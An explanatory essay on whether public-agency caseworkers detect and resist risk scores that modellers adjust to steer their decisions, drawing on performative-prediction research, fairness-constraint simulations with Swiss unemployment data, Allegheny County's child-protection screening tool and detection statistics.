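# Strategic mistrust among caseworkers who suspect that risk scores are steering them

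## What does it mean to suspect that a risk score is steering you?

Many public agencies give their frontline staff a risk score, a statistical model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is for one person or family, and leave the decision to the staff. An adviser in a public employment office, for example, might see each new client's estimated chance of long-term unemployment. After a few years she knows roughly what to expect, such as 30% for a warehouse worker with a steady record and 50% for a woman returning to work after a decade of childcare. One spring, the scores for women with care duties start coming out ten percentage points higher, and nobody explains why. Her clients may have changed because a large local employer closed, or someone may have retrained the model on newer data. Or the agency may want more women in its training courses and have raised their scores because it knows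 that advisers give course places to clients with high scores. In that case, the agency chose the scores for their effect on her decisions.

The adviser is a caseworker, which here includes people who screen calls to child-protection hotlines. The modeller is whoever designs, trains or adjusts the model, including the agency that commissions it. The historical level for a given kind of case is the scores or outcome rates that a caseworker has learned to expect. Steering means choosing a score for the decision it will produce instead of for its accuracy. Strategic mistrust means that a caseworker changes how they respond to a score because they believe somebody chose it to influence their decision.

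### How a score reaches a decision

Employment services use scores to sort clients early, before anyone knows who will find work unaided. According to the European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), 63% of the public employment services in its European network report using AI to profile clients or match them with vacancies. The scores usually predict long-term unemployment. In Germany that means more than a year without work, which happened in about 15% of the cases in the records used in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025).

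Risk tools differ in what they show caseworkers and how much they leave them to decide. According to the OECD, Estonia's tool uses 60 variables to rate a client's chance of entering work and risk of returning to unemployment, each on a scale from very low to high. Counsellors see both ratings and the ten factors that most affect them, then make the final decision. Most such tools leave the final decision to counsellors, according to the OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of advice to Bulgaria's employment agency. The same chapter describes a Dutch arrangement that gives the score more influence. Only jobseekers at high risk get an early face-to-face interview, and the rest use computerised services unless they are still unemployed after six months.

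In child protection, the scored decision comes earlier still, when someone reports a family. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the fullest recent description of it. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were also on the team that built the tool. State law requires the county to investigate certain reports of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a hotline screener recommends whether to "screen in" the family for an investigation, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

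Before deciding whether to screen a family in for investigation, the screener reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool. For each child in the home, the model estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses child-protection, court, jail and birth records, among others, but not race. The screener sees only the highest score among the children, on a scale from 1 to 20. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, a "High Risk Protocol" notice replaces the number, investigation becomes the default, and screening the family out requires a supervisor's explicit approval. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a "Low Risk Protocol" notice recommends screening out, but staff don't need approval to investigate instead. In all other cases, the screener sees the score, and neither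 choice is the default.

An override is a decision that departs from the score or the rule attached to it, and overrides are common. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that from December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed the high-risk default in 61% of the referrals that triggered it.

Even an accurately reported score can be read in different ways. Allegheny County's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. But the model that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe predicts removal by a court, which is itself an official decision. A screener who thinks an 18 describes the risk of harm will weigh it differently from one who thinks it describes what courts are likely to do.

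Agencies have reasons not to let the score decide. A counsellor can ask clients about things that registers leave out. The Bulgarian registers that the OECD examined, for example, hold nothing on a client's job preferences, skill gaps or access to a car. Policy also rarely settles the individual case. A caseworker has to do her best for the client in front of her, treat all clients fairly and enforce the institution's rules, and these demands can conflict.

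Discretion also gives modellers a reason to steer caseworkers. If a cut-off score decided every case, a modeller who wanted different decisions could move the cut-off. When caseworkers decide, the modeller has to influence them.

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a case's features to its outcome as a chain. A case has features *X*, such as age, work history or earlier referrals. The model turns them into a score, *R(X)* = E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome for cases with those features. Someone then sorts the scores into categories, often with a threshold *t*, so that a case counts as high risk when *R(X)* > *t*. The caseworker makes a decision *D*, and an outcome *Y* eventually follows. The score affects the outcome only through the decision.

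A small invented calculation shows how much hangs on that link. Let *d(r)* be the share of clients with score *r* whom our adviser sends on a course, and let *τ* be the course's effect on a client's chance of long-term unemployment. If the modeller raises a client's score from *r* to *r′* and nothing else changes, that client's chance changes by

[*d(r′)* − *d(r)*] × *τ*.

Suppose the adviser sends 20% of clients scored 40% and 60% of clients scored 60% to the course, which cuts the chance of long-term unemployment by ten percentage points. Raising a client's score from 40% to 60% then lowers that chance by four points. But this calculation assumes that *d* is a fixed habit. If the adviser works out why the scores went up and starts treating a 60% the way she used to treat a 40%, the four-point reduction disappears.

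### Predictions that change what they predict

A score that works through decisions in this way is a performative prediction, meaning that it affects the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces concern about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy it describes.

Some performative predictions are self-defeating, sometimes by design. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US school districts that estimate each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to students whose chance is low. When the help works, the student graduates and the forecast turns out wrong.

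Other predictions are self-fulfilling. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025), the paper closest to the problem here, describes an employment service that keeps its best courses for clients at moderate risk because it assumes that high-risk clients would not benefit. The high-risk clients then stay unemployed partly because they got no course, which makes the scores look accurate. The example is only partly hypothetical, since Zezulka and Genin had already found in Swiss administrative data that high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them.

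A high risk score can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling, depending on how the caseworker interprets it. "High risk" can mean that the client will probably stay unemployed unless the caseworker steps in, or that the client will stay unemployed whatever the caseworker does. Zezulka and Genin point out that an ordinary risk score doesn't specify which is meant, so caseworkers interpret it according to their own outlook.

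This complicates the most natural check on a score, which is calibration, or how well scores match observed frequencies. If 200 clients each have a score of 30%, about 60 of them should become long-term unemployed. On a scale like Allegheny's, a 14 is a position, not a percentage, but one can still check whether families with a 14 have the outcome as often as the agency's past figures imply.

But a suspicious caseworker can learn less from calibration than she might hope. The employment service that withholds courses from high-risk clients can have well-calibrated scores. A service that sends the same clients on effective courses will find that its scores were too high, though nobody inflated them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) formalises the first case by showing that a modeller can always find predictions that shape outcomes and stay calibrated, but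 that such predictions are not always desirable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways a model can come to predict well. It can be fitted to the world as it is, which they call learning, or its predictions can be used to change the world, which they call steering. They have in mind digital platforms that steer consumers to serve the platform's objectives. In a public agency, the person being steered is an official with a duty to decide, and the objective may be one she would endorse, such as narrowing a gender gap. Agencies can have several motives for altering a score, some of them respectable, but the caseworker sees only the resulting score.

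### Other reasons to discount a score

Our adviser might start ignoring the scores without suspecting anybody of anything.

She might dislike algorithms. Some people prefer a human assessment to a statistical one even when the human does worse. An adviser with that attitude objects to the type of source, so she would have discounted the scores before the spring as well as after it.

A caseworker might distrust a risk score because she has seen the model fail. Raji and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. In an outside test, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised too many false alarms, and its users came to distrust it. A nurse can stop reacting to such alerts without suspecting the vendor's motives, and she might trust them again after a run of accurate ones.

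Or she might depart from the score because she knows something about the client that it doesn't reflect. For example, he may have just lost his driving licence, or have a job offer that he hasn't yet reported. Her view of the model doesn't change, and she follows the score for the next client.

Strategic mistrust is the only one of these that requires a belief about the modeller's intentions. In a thought experiment, the adviser gets two scores of 60% for the same client, from models with the same record of accuracy, and learns that the agency set one of the scores to fill its courses. If she treats the two scores differently, the difference is strategic mistrust.

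In practice, the reasons for distrusting a score are hard to separate. An adviser who thinks the agency is inflating scores will also think they are too high, which sounds like ordinary doubt about accuracy. But she infers the direction of the error from the agency's supposed motive, possibly before any case has gone wrong. A good record may not reassure her, because scores that are self-fulfilling also have good records.

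Suspecting that a score is steering you is also related to disagreeing with its goals, but either can occur without the other. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) warns that frontline staff who disagree with a reform may ignore the scores meant to carry it out. They can do this without suspecting that anyone has tampered with the numbers. Conversely, an adviser can favour more training for women and still object to being steered towards it.

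The suspicion can also be wrong. The OECD advises employment services to retrain their models regularly as labour markets change. Allegheny County re-estimated its model in November 2018 and updated it again two months later, when the available data changed. To a caseworker, such routine maintenance could look just like steering. Strategic mistrust depends on what she believes, so a modeller who isn't trying to steer her can still provoke it.

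This complicates research, because agencies record decisions much more readily than reasons. Staff in Allegheny set aside about four in ten high-risk defaults, which any of the motives above could explain. Inattention is not a sign of suspicion either. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that the child welfare workers it studied disregarded scores in the middle of the range and attended to the extremes.

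### The claim in three steps

Zezulka and Genin state the claim that steering defeats itself most clearly in a story they say they "freely invented". Modellers in Austria want to narrow the gap between women's and men's chances of finding work again. They notice that caseworkers in Graz reserve places in good courses for clients at moderate risk, so they label more of the unemployed women there as moderate risk. At first this works. Then the caseworkers see that the estimates have "shifted from historical levels" and begin to suspect that the model understates risk. They respond by reserving places for clients labelled low risk, who are more often men, and the modellers' plan fails. The modellers had allowed for how caseworkers react to scores, but they assumed that this reaction, *d* in the notation above, would not change.

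Taken apart, the story makes three claims:

1. Modellers move scores away from their historical levels in order to change decisions.
2. Caseworkers notice the movement and attribute it to the modellers' aims.
3. Caseworkers then respond differently to the scores, enough to weaken or reverse the intended effect.

The chain can break at any of these points. Agencies may rarely steer, caseworkers may see too few similar cases to spot a shift, or they may spot it and carry on as before because the default is easier. The sections below therefore test each step separately. The third step has at least some theoretical support. In *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) apply economic models of strategic communication and conclude that manipulating predictions to express policy preferences strips them of information and can lead decision-makers to ignore them. Their result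 concerns idealised decision-makers. Field evidence is needed to establish whether hotline screeners and employment advisers behave the same way, and the Graz story can't provide it because it is invented.

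## Why would a modeller move scores away from historical levels?

In the Graz story, the modellers moved women's scores because they wanted different decisions, but modellers can also have reasons unrelated to anyone's decisions. One way to sort the reasons is to ask whether the new score is still the modeller's best estimate of the outcome she says it predicts. If it is, she is reporting honestly even if the score turns out to be wrong, but she isn't if she knowingly publishes some other number, however good her motive.

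### The clients, the data or the model changed

Scores may move because the people being scored have changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction. It separates shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts that the model itself causes. It also distinguishes a change in who turns up from a change in how people's features relate to their outcomes. Suppose a factory closes and its older workers register as unemployed. The average score in our adviser's caseload rises, but each type of client keeps the same score. If the closure also makes it harder for every warehouse worker to find work, a warehouse worker's score should rise too, but it may not until someone retrains the model.

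Retraining can move scores even in a steady labour market, because the new data include the effects of the old scores. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a loop in which a modeller fits a model, its use changes the outcomes, and she then has to deal with those changes.

Our adviser expects the woman returning to work after a decade of childcare to have a score of 50%. Suppose the modeller got that figure from years in which no such client went on a course, that a course cuts a client's risk by ten percentage points, and that advisers send a share of these clients equal to their score. At a score of 50%, half of them take a course, and 45% of the group become long-term unemployed. The modeller retrains the model and publishes 45%. Slightly fewer clients then take a course, so 45.5% become long-term unemployed. After another round the score settles at about 45.5%, where it matches the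 outcome it helps to produce. Theorists call such a prediction a fixed point, or performatively stable. The score has dropped by nearly five points, although this kind of client hasn't changed and nobody has steered anyone.

Changes in record-keeping can also make a modeller rebuild her model. When Allegheny County replaced the first version of its screening tool in late 2018, it dropped public-benefit records because they no longer matched the data behind the original model. According to the county's April 2019 methodology report, it also dropped most of its behavioural-health variables because the definitions of the diagnoses had changed. It added birth records and the allegations themselves, which the first version had not used.

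Some scores move because of a mistake, not because a modeller honestly updated them or tried to influence anyone. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in an April 2024 research summary that, during the tool's first year, a fault made it display wrong scores for some families.

### The score predicts something else

In the same rebuild, Allegheny changed what its tool predicted. The first version combined two models. One predicted removal, as the tool still does, and the other estimated the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The screener saw a single number, the highest that either model gave to any child in the family.

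Allegheny County gives the example of a family with two children. The older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The screener sees the highest score, 15. The second version kept only the removal model, so the screener would now see a 12 if the removal scores had stayed the same.

By itself, dropping the re-referral model could only lower a family's score or leave it unchanged. But the county changed the variables and the statistical method at the same time, so a family's score could have moved either way. A screener comparing a score of 12 this year with a score of 15 last year would be comparing estimates of different things.

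The county had mixed reasons for the change. Two of them suggest that removal is the better outcome to predict. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute, with repeated calls about the same issue, rather than serious abuse. And when the county's researchers compared the scores with hospital records of children's injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model. The county was also concerned about race, because Black children are more overrepresented in initial referrals than at any later stage, and a model of future referrals reproduces that disparity. Finally, screeners had found that families with high re-referral scores often didn't seem to need investigating.

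So the county chose the new outcome partly with decisions in mind. The score was still honest in the sense used here, because the county said what the score now predicted and the number was its best estimate of that. But an agency could quietly steer caseworkers by picking whichever outcome gives high scores to the families it wants flagged, and every individual score would still be a best estimate.

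A modeller can also change the labels attached to scores without changing the scores themselves. Allegheny County's low-risk notice was once limited to scores below 11 and children aged 12 or over. By April 2024, according to the county's Department of Human Services, it had been extended to scores up to 12 and children aged seven or over. A family could now be labelled low risk with the same score as before.

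### Fairness constraints

Modellers who want to adjust a group's scores for fairness are often responding to a model that accurately describes an unfair world. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) discusses a model proposed for Austria's employment service. One of its inputs was an "obligation to care", which lowered a person's predicted chance of finding work and, by design, applied only to women. The justification was that it reflected the "harsh reality" of who looks after children and relatives. But if the service withholds help from people with poor prospects, those women lose places on courses because of an accurate score.

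A modeller who wants to avoid this can require the predictions to satisfy a fairness constraint. Statistical parity requires scores to be independent of group membership. With a threshold *t* for high risk, it means that the model labels the same share of women and men as high risk:

P(*R* > *t* | woman) = P(*R* > *t* | man).

Equal opportunity concerns only the people who do become long-term unemployed (*Y* = 1). Among them, the model must have labelled the same share of women and men as high risk:

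P(*R* > *t* | *Y* = 1, woman) = P(*R* > *t* | *Y* = 1, man).

Suppose a model labels 40% of women and 28% of men as high risk. To reach statistical parity, the modeller has to lower women's scores, raise men's, or do both until the two percentages are equal. Equal opportunity requires equal percentages only among people who will become long-term unemployed. If the model labels 55% of these women but only 38% of these men as high risk, the modeller again has to lower women's scores or raise men's.

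A score adjusted in this way is no longer the modeller's best estimate for the individual client. But she isn't necessarily steering, because she may be correcting a property of the predictions without considering how caseworkers will use them. She is steering if she imposes the constraint because she expects it to lead to more course places for women.

A modeller may also have to keep adjusting scores to maintain a fairness constraint. Zezulka and Genin cite a 2022 result by Mishler and Dalmasso about a stricter criterion than equal opportunity, one that also equalises false alarm rates. A model that satisfies this criterion in the training data will violate it after deployment, because the scores change decisions and the decisions change outcomes.

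### What the constraints did in Swiss data

Zezulka and Genin simulated the effect of such constraints on actual unemployment. They used records of about 100,000 people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Long-term unemployment was 43.6% among women and 39.7% among men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. They kept only the German-speaking cantons and removed people who had found work before a programme would have started, which left 64,296 people. They trained the models on half of these people and ran the simulation on the other half.

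They began by estimating how each of six programmes would change each person's risk. Vocational training and computer courses each cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points on average, while job-search programmes, by far the most common, slightly raised it. The two best programmes had fewer than 900 places between them for the 32,148 people in the simulation, so the order of priority mattered a great deal.

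Zezulka and Genin built three sets of risk scores: one unconstrained, one with a statistical-parity constraint and one with an equal-opportunity constraint. They then ranked people under two policies. The first, modelled on Flanders in Belgium, puts those at highest risk first. The second, modelled on the Austrian proposal, puts people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk ahead of everyone else. They filled the programmes in order of priority. In one version, each person got the most effective programme that still had room, and in another, a random one. They also tested increasing the number of places up to fivefold.

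The table gives rates of long-term unemployment under the Flemish policy when each person gets the most effective programme available. The last column shows the gap when there are five times as many programme places.

| Scores used | Women | Men | Gap (points) | Gap with five times the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual decisions in 2003) | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 | – |
| Unconstrained | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 0.9 |
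| Statistical parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Both constraints left women worse off than the unconstrained scores did. Women's unconstrained scores were higher on average, which gave more of them priority for the good courses. The constraints moved their scores closer to men's, so some of those places went to men. At the original number of places, the equal opportunity constraint left the gap slightly wider than it had been in 2003.

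The constraints mostly changed who benefited. In the detailed results, overall long-term unemployment was 38.6% with all three sets of scores, although the paper's abstract says that the constraints also undermine efforts to lower it.

With unconstrained scores, the Austrian-style policy produced the same overall rate of 38.6%, so holding back courses from the people at highest risk didn't improve it. The constraints widened the gender gap under this policy too, from 3.4 points to 3.8 or 3.9. Lowering women's scores as a group didn't help them in the Swiss data, even under a policy that favours the middle band, whereas the modellers in the Graz story expected it to help by moving women into that band. The reason may be that lower scores pushed some women out of the bottom of the band while bringing others in at the top.

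Someone who checked only the accuracy of these scores would have missed the constraints, because all three sets classified 64% to 65% of people correctly. A check by gender would have shown more. Among people labelled as high risk, women went on to become long-term unemployed more often than men, by 6 percentage points with the unconstrained scores and by 8 with the equal-opportunity scores. The high-risk label therefore understated women's risk relative to men's, and the equal-opportunity constraint made this worse.

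The simulation shows only what a constraint could do if everyone complied with it. Its priority lists follow mechanically from the scores, and it doesn't model caseworkers questioning why women's scores have fallen. It also relies on estimated programme effects, which Zezulka and Genin assume would stay the same with five times as many places.

### Scores that come true and scores that do good

A modeller who knows that caseworkers will react to her scores can look for scores that come true once she has published them, like the 45.5% above. Or she can steer the caseworkers by picking the scores whose consequences she likes best, whether or not those scores come true.

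Let *f(p)* be the chance of the outcome if the modeller publishes the score *p*. A score comes true when *f(p)* = *p*. In the course example, *f(p)* = 0.5 − 0.1*p*, and the only solution is about 45.5%, but other cases can have several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. In the paper's version, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. A forecaster who chooses 10% because she would prefer the bank to survive influences the outcome without losing any accuracy.

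A modeller who considers only accuracy may end up with a bad forecast that comes true. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, studied a group project that succeeds only if enough people give something up to contribute. A public forecast predicts who will contribute. Each person who believes it contributes only if it implies that the project would be exactly one contributor short without them. A forecast that nobody will contribute therefore comes true. They found that a forecaster who keeps retraining for accuracy will probably end up with a failed project, even when a forecast of success could also have come true.

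Juan Perdomo makes the strongest mathematical case for steering in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. The predictions he considers stay calibrated after publication, even within many subgroups at once. They are also stable, meaning that no alternative in the comparison set would have fitted the resulting outcomes better. But this test does not account for the different outcomes that other predictions would have produced.

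In his example, the true chance of the outcome depends on the forecast the modeller publishes. It is one percentage point higher than the forecast if she publishes 50% or less, and one point lower if she publishes more than 50%. She can stay almost perfectly calibrated by publishing 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% the other half, because the outcome then occurs about half the time. But these forecasts don't help anyone tell which cases will have the outcome, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. If she had published 0% every time, the outcome would have occurred 1% of the time and the error would have been 0.01.

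If the outcome is long-term unemployment, the calibrated modeller has left half her clients out of work when she could have got the figure down to 1%, which seems an excellent reason to steer. But accuracy alone doesn't favour the forecast that does this, because publishing 100% would give the same error of 0.01 with 99% of clients out of work. To choose the better forecast, a modeller needs some aim besides accuracy, and somebody has to decide what that aim should be.

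The example also gives the forecast far more power than a risk score is likely to have. In the course example, the most the modeller could do for the woman returning to work is publish a score of 100%. Every such client would then get a course, and their risk would fall from 45.5% to 40%. To achieve that reduction, the modeller would have to publish a score 60 percentage points too high, and the advisers would have to keep responding to scores as they always had.

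Philosophers disagree about whether modellers should use predictions to influence people. Fybish and Susnjak summarise Donal Khosrowi's distinction between an "appraisal" view, on which the influence of predictions can be good, and a "mitigation" view, on which modellers should anticipate people's responses and correct for them. Khosrowi objects that the appraisal view lets the modeller's values into the model and can damage its credibility, and that the mitigation view may give up real benefits. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, reports a widely held view that scientists shouldn't deliberately use performative models to bring about changes they consider desirable. He defends this view as a worry about paternalism that infringes people's autonomy.

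A public agency has a better claim to steer decisions than a scientist does, since narrowing a gender gap may be part of its job. It may also have a more modest aim, such as offsetting a bias it knows its caseworkers have. Either way, the caseworker can object that she has to answer for a decision that someone else shaped without telling her.

### Steering that nobody intended

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can alone be enough to make her distort her predictions, too. The reward is usually based on a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives her the best expected score when she reports what she believes. That guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows how it fails otherwise.

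In one of Chan's models, the true chance of an event drifts part of the way towards whatever the forecaster publishes. Suppose the chance is 70%, it drifts a quarter of the way, and her penalty is the squared distance between her forecast and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). If she honestly reports 70%, nothing moves, and her expected penalty is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.210.

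If she reports 80%, the chance rises to 72.5%, and her expected penalty is

0.725 × 0.2² + 0.275 × 0.8² = 0.205.

Her forecast is now 7.5 points too high, but her score is better. She gains because an event with a 72.5% chance is easier to predict than one with a 70% chance. According to Chan's formula, 80% is her best report. Below 50% the incentive reverses, and she does better by understating the risk. Fines for misreporting reduce the distortion, but with a strictly proper scoring rule no finite fine eliminates it.

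The problem extends beyond Chan's models. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never one that comes true. But under the squared penalty, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the distance between the report and 50%. In the example, that limit is 0.25 × 30 points, exactly the 7.5 points above. In the course example, where a ten-point rise in the score changes the client's risk by one point, the distortion would be less than half a point.

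Whether a real modeller would end up doing this depends on how she chooses her models. If she retrains on last year's outcomes, she takes them as given and gains nothing by influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining leads to predictions that come true. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) greatly widens the range of settings in which ordinary learning algorithms are known to reach stable predictions.

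The risk is greater if an agency tries out several models in the field and keeps the one that is most accurate there. That model may have won because caseworkers' decisions made its predictions come true. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, describe a criminal-justice version. A risk tool rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, he goes to jail, and mainly because of his time there, he commits further crimes. In a field comparison of models, the tool's rating would count as a correct prediction.

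These results all concern idealised forecasters. They show that a modeller can have a motive to steer, or can drift into steering, but they aren't evidence that any employment service or child-protection agency has done so. Allegheny's changes of data and target, by contrast, are publicly documented.

### What the caseworker sees

Our adviser knows only that women returning to work after a decade of childcare used to score 50% and now score 45%.

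The retrained model may give these women lower scores because courses have been helping them. In that case the caseworker should keep sending them on courses, although she could easily take the lower number to mean that they need less help. If the modeller has dropped a variable or redefined the outcome, the old and new scores aren't comparable, and her sense of what counts as a high score is out of date. If the cause is a fairness constraint, the new score probably understates these women's risk, and she would do better to add a few points back. If the cause is a plan like the one in Graz, her response might depend on whether she shares the agency's aim. If the agency chose the model because it did best in a pilot, even the agency may not know that the scores are influencing her. The cause may also be a software fault, in which case the women's scores will return to 50% next week.

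## How can a caseworker tell that the scores have moved?

Our adviser has to notice that the scores have moved before she can wonder why. Her clients differ from one another and from month to month, so she has to distinguish a change in the model from ordinary variation in her caseload.

The simplest check is for a caseworker to look at the share of her clients with high scores, but that share changes when she gets different clients as well as when the model changes. Scores for a familiar kind of client, such as a warehouse worker or a woman returning from childcare, are more informative because she already expects a particular score.

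Scoring the same person or family twice is an even better test. If a caseworker reruns an old file with the same entries and gets a different number, the model or the data feeding it must have changed, and one such file is enough to prove it. Returning clients are a weaker test because their scores may change with their circumstances. A man who registers again is older and has had another spell of unemployment, and a second report to a child-protection hotline lengthens the family's record.

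She can also ask colleagues what they have been seeing and eventually compare the scores with what happened to the clients.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the share of the adviser's clients scored as high risk rises from its usual 30% to 40%. She sees 25 new clients a month, so she should now expect ten high scores instead of seven or eight. But even at the old rate, she would see ten or more in about one month in five.

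To do better, she needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. A common standard is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power: if the share is still 30%, she raises a false alarm only 5% of the time, and if it has risen to 40%, she catches the rise 80% of the time. The number of cases she needs is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / 0.1]² ≈ 136.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.1 is the size of the rise. Among 136 clients, she would expect about 41 high scores if nothing had changed and 54 if the share had risen. She raises the alarm if she counts 50 or more.

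An adviser who sees 25 clients a month takes more than five months to reach 136 clients, while ten advisers who pool their records take about 16 days.

The calculation assumes she knows the old share exactly. If she has to estimate it from a sample of earlier clients, she needs about 280 clients from each period. A smaller rise takes much longer to detect.

| Change in the high-risk share | New cases needed | One adviser | Ten advisers pooling records |
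|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40%, old share known | 136 | 5.4 months | 16 days |
| 30% to 40%, old share estimated from 280 earlier cases | 280 | 11 months | 5 weeks |
| 30% to 35%, old share known | 534 | 21 months | 9 weeks |

Pooling works only if the advisers count every case. Colleagues who swap stories over lunch will mostly remember the surprising scores, so the cases ten of them recall will be a poor sample of 250 clients.

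If the adviser sees the scores and not just a high-risk label, she can detect a change faster from clients of a familiar kind. Suppose scores for women returning from childcare average 50%, with a standard deviation of eight points. She needs four such clients to detect a rise in the average to 60% by the same standard, and about 16 to detect a drop to 45%, like the one the retrained model produced.

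A caseworker knows many kinds of client, and the more kinds she tests, the more likely she is to find one whose scores look odd by chance. If she applies the 5% test to 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming that the tests are independent. Repeating the test every month until it gives a positive result also makes a false alarm more likely.

### Shifts that leave the average alone

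A modeller who wants to avoid notice can raise some scores and lower others. Suppose half the adviser's clients are women, and the model labels 35% of the women and 25% of the men as high risk, which makes 30% overall. If the modeller changes the figures to 45% and 15%, the overall share is still 30%, so the adviser can't detect the change by counting high scores, even over many years.

A caseworker could catch the change by counting women separately. She would need about 145 women, or nearly a year of her own cases. But she would first have to think of dividing her clients by gender rather than by age, district or nationality. Each further division leaves fewer cases in each group and adds another chance of a false alarm.

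An agency that is steering caseworkers may leave the average score unchanged even if it isn't trying to hide the steering. When the number of course places is fixed, the agency wants to influence who gets them, and it gains nothing from labelling more people as high risk overall.

A modeller can also shift the scores gradually. If the high-risk share rises by one percentage point a month, an adviser who compares each month with the previous few will hardly see a difference, and her idea of the historical level will rise along with the scores. To detect the change, she would need a written record of the share from before it began.

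### Waiting for the outcomes

Calibration, the match between scores and outcomes, seems to offer a check that doesn't depend on remembering old scores.

This check is slow. The adviser needs about 151 clients with a score of 60% to tell a true rate of 50% from one of 60% by the same standard. If she sees five a month, reaching that number takes two and a half years, and she then has to wait another year to learn whether the last of them found work.

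It can also give the wrong answer, because her decisions change the outcomes. An honest score can look too high because the courses worked, and an inflated one can look right. Suppose a group of clients has a 50% risk of long-term unemployment without a course and a 40% risk with one. They would normally get a course, so an honest forecast would be 40%, but the agency publishes 50%. Its advisers keep courses for people at moderate risk, so they turn these clients away. Half of them then become long-term unemployed, which makes the inflated score look accurate.

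Sometimes the decision also determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A child-protection agency finds out whether a family needs services by investigating the family. If the screener closes the case, nobody investigates, and a low score may never be checked.

Some caseworkers rarely learn the outcomes. Dutch probation officers use a tool called OxRec to estimate whether a suspect or offender will reoffend within two years. They may adopt its estimate or give reasons for departing from it. The Dutch justice inspectorate reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the software had been miscalculating this risk since its introduction in 2018. It had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and used the wrong weight for drug problems. The inspectorate estimated from simulations that if the probation service had applied the tool as intended, about 21% of cases would have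 fallen into a different risk category, usually a higher one.

These faults went unnoticed for years, and the inspectorate found them by examining the program code and design documents. Probation officers often don't know whether the people they assess go on to reoffend. The probation service regarded the algorithm as a way to give them feedback, and told them in an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. The faults had also been there from the first day, so the scores never shifted, and comparing new scores with old ones would not have revealed the problem.

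Prompt feedback might not be enough either. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of trials, the rating didn't change. People were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they had expected. When they did, the change was about as large as a standard statistical rule for learning from evidence would give.

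Biswas and colleagues point out that an unchanged rating can hide a small change of mind, because people round their answers or don't bother to adjust them. Still, if caseworkers' beliefs about a model also move in occasional jumps, a series of small surprises may not change those beliefs.

### What screeners did with wrong scores in Allegheny

The best field evidence on whether caseworkers can tell a wrong score from a right one comes from a fault in the first version of Allegheny County's screening tool. Some of its queries for a family's records wrongly returned zero, so the model calculated the score from an incomplete history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one the screener saw.

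They studied decisions from the tool's launch to December 2017. They left out families already under investigation and reports that the county had to investigate by law, because screeners had no choice in those cases.

Screeners treated families with the same displayed score differently depending on whether the score was right, so they were not simply following the display. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The county's decisions about services also supported the screeners' choices. Of the families they sent for investigation, the county accepted for services more than half of those with understated scores, but only 15% of the others.

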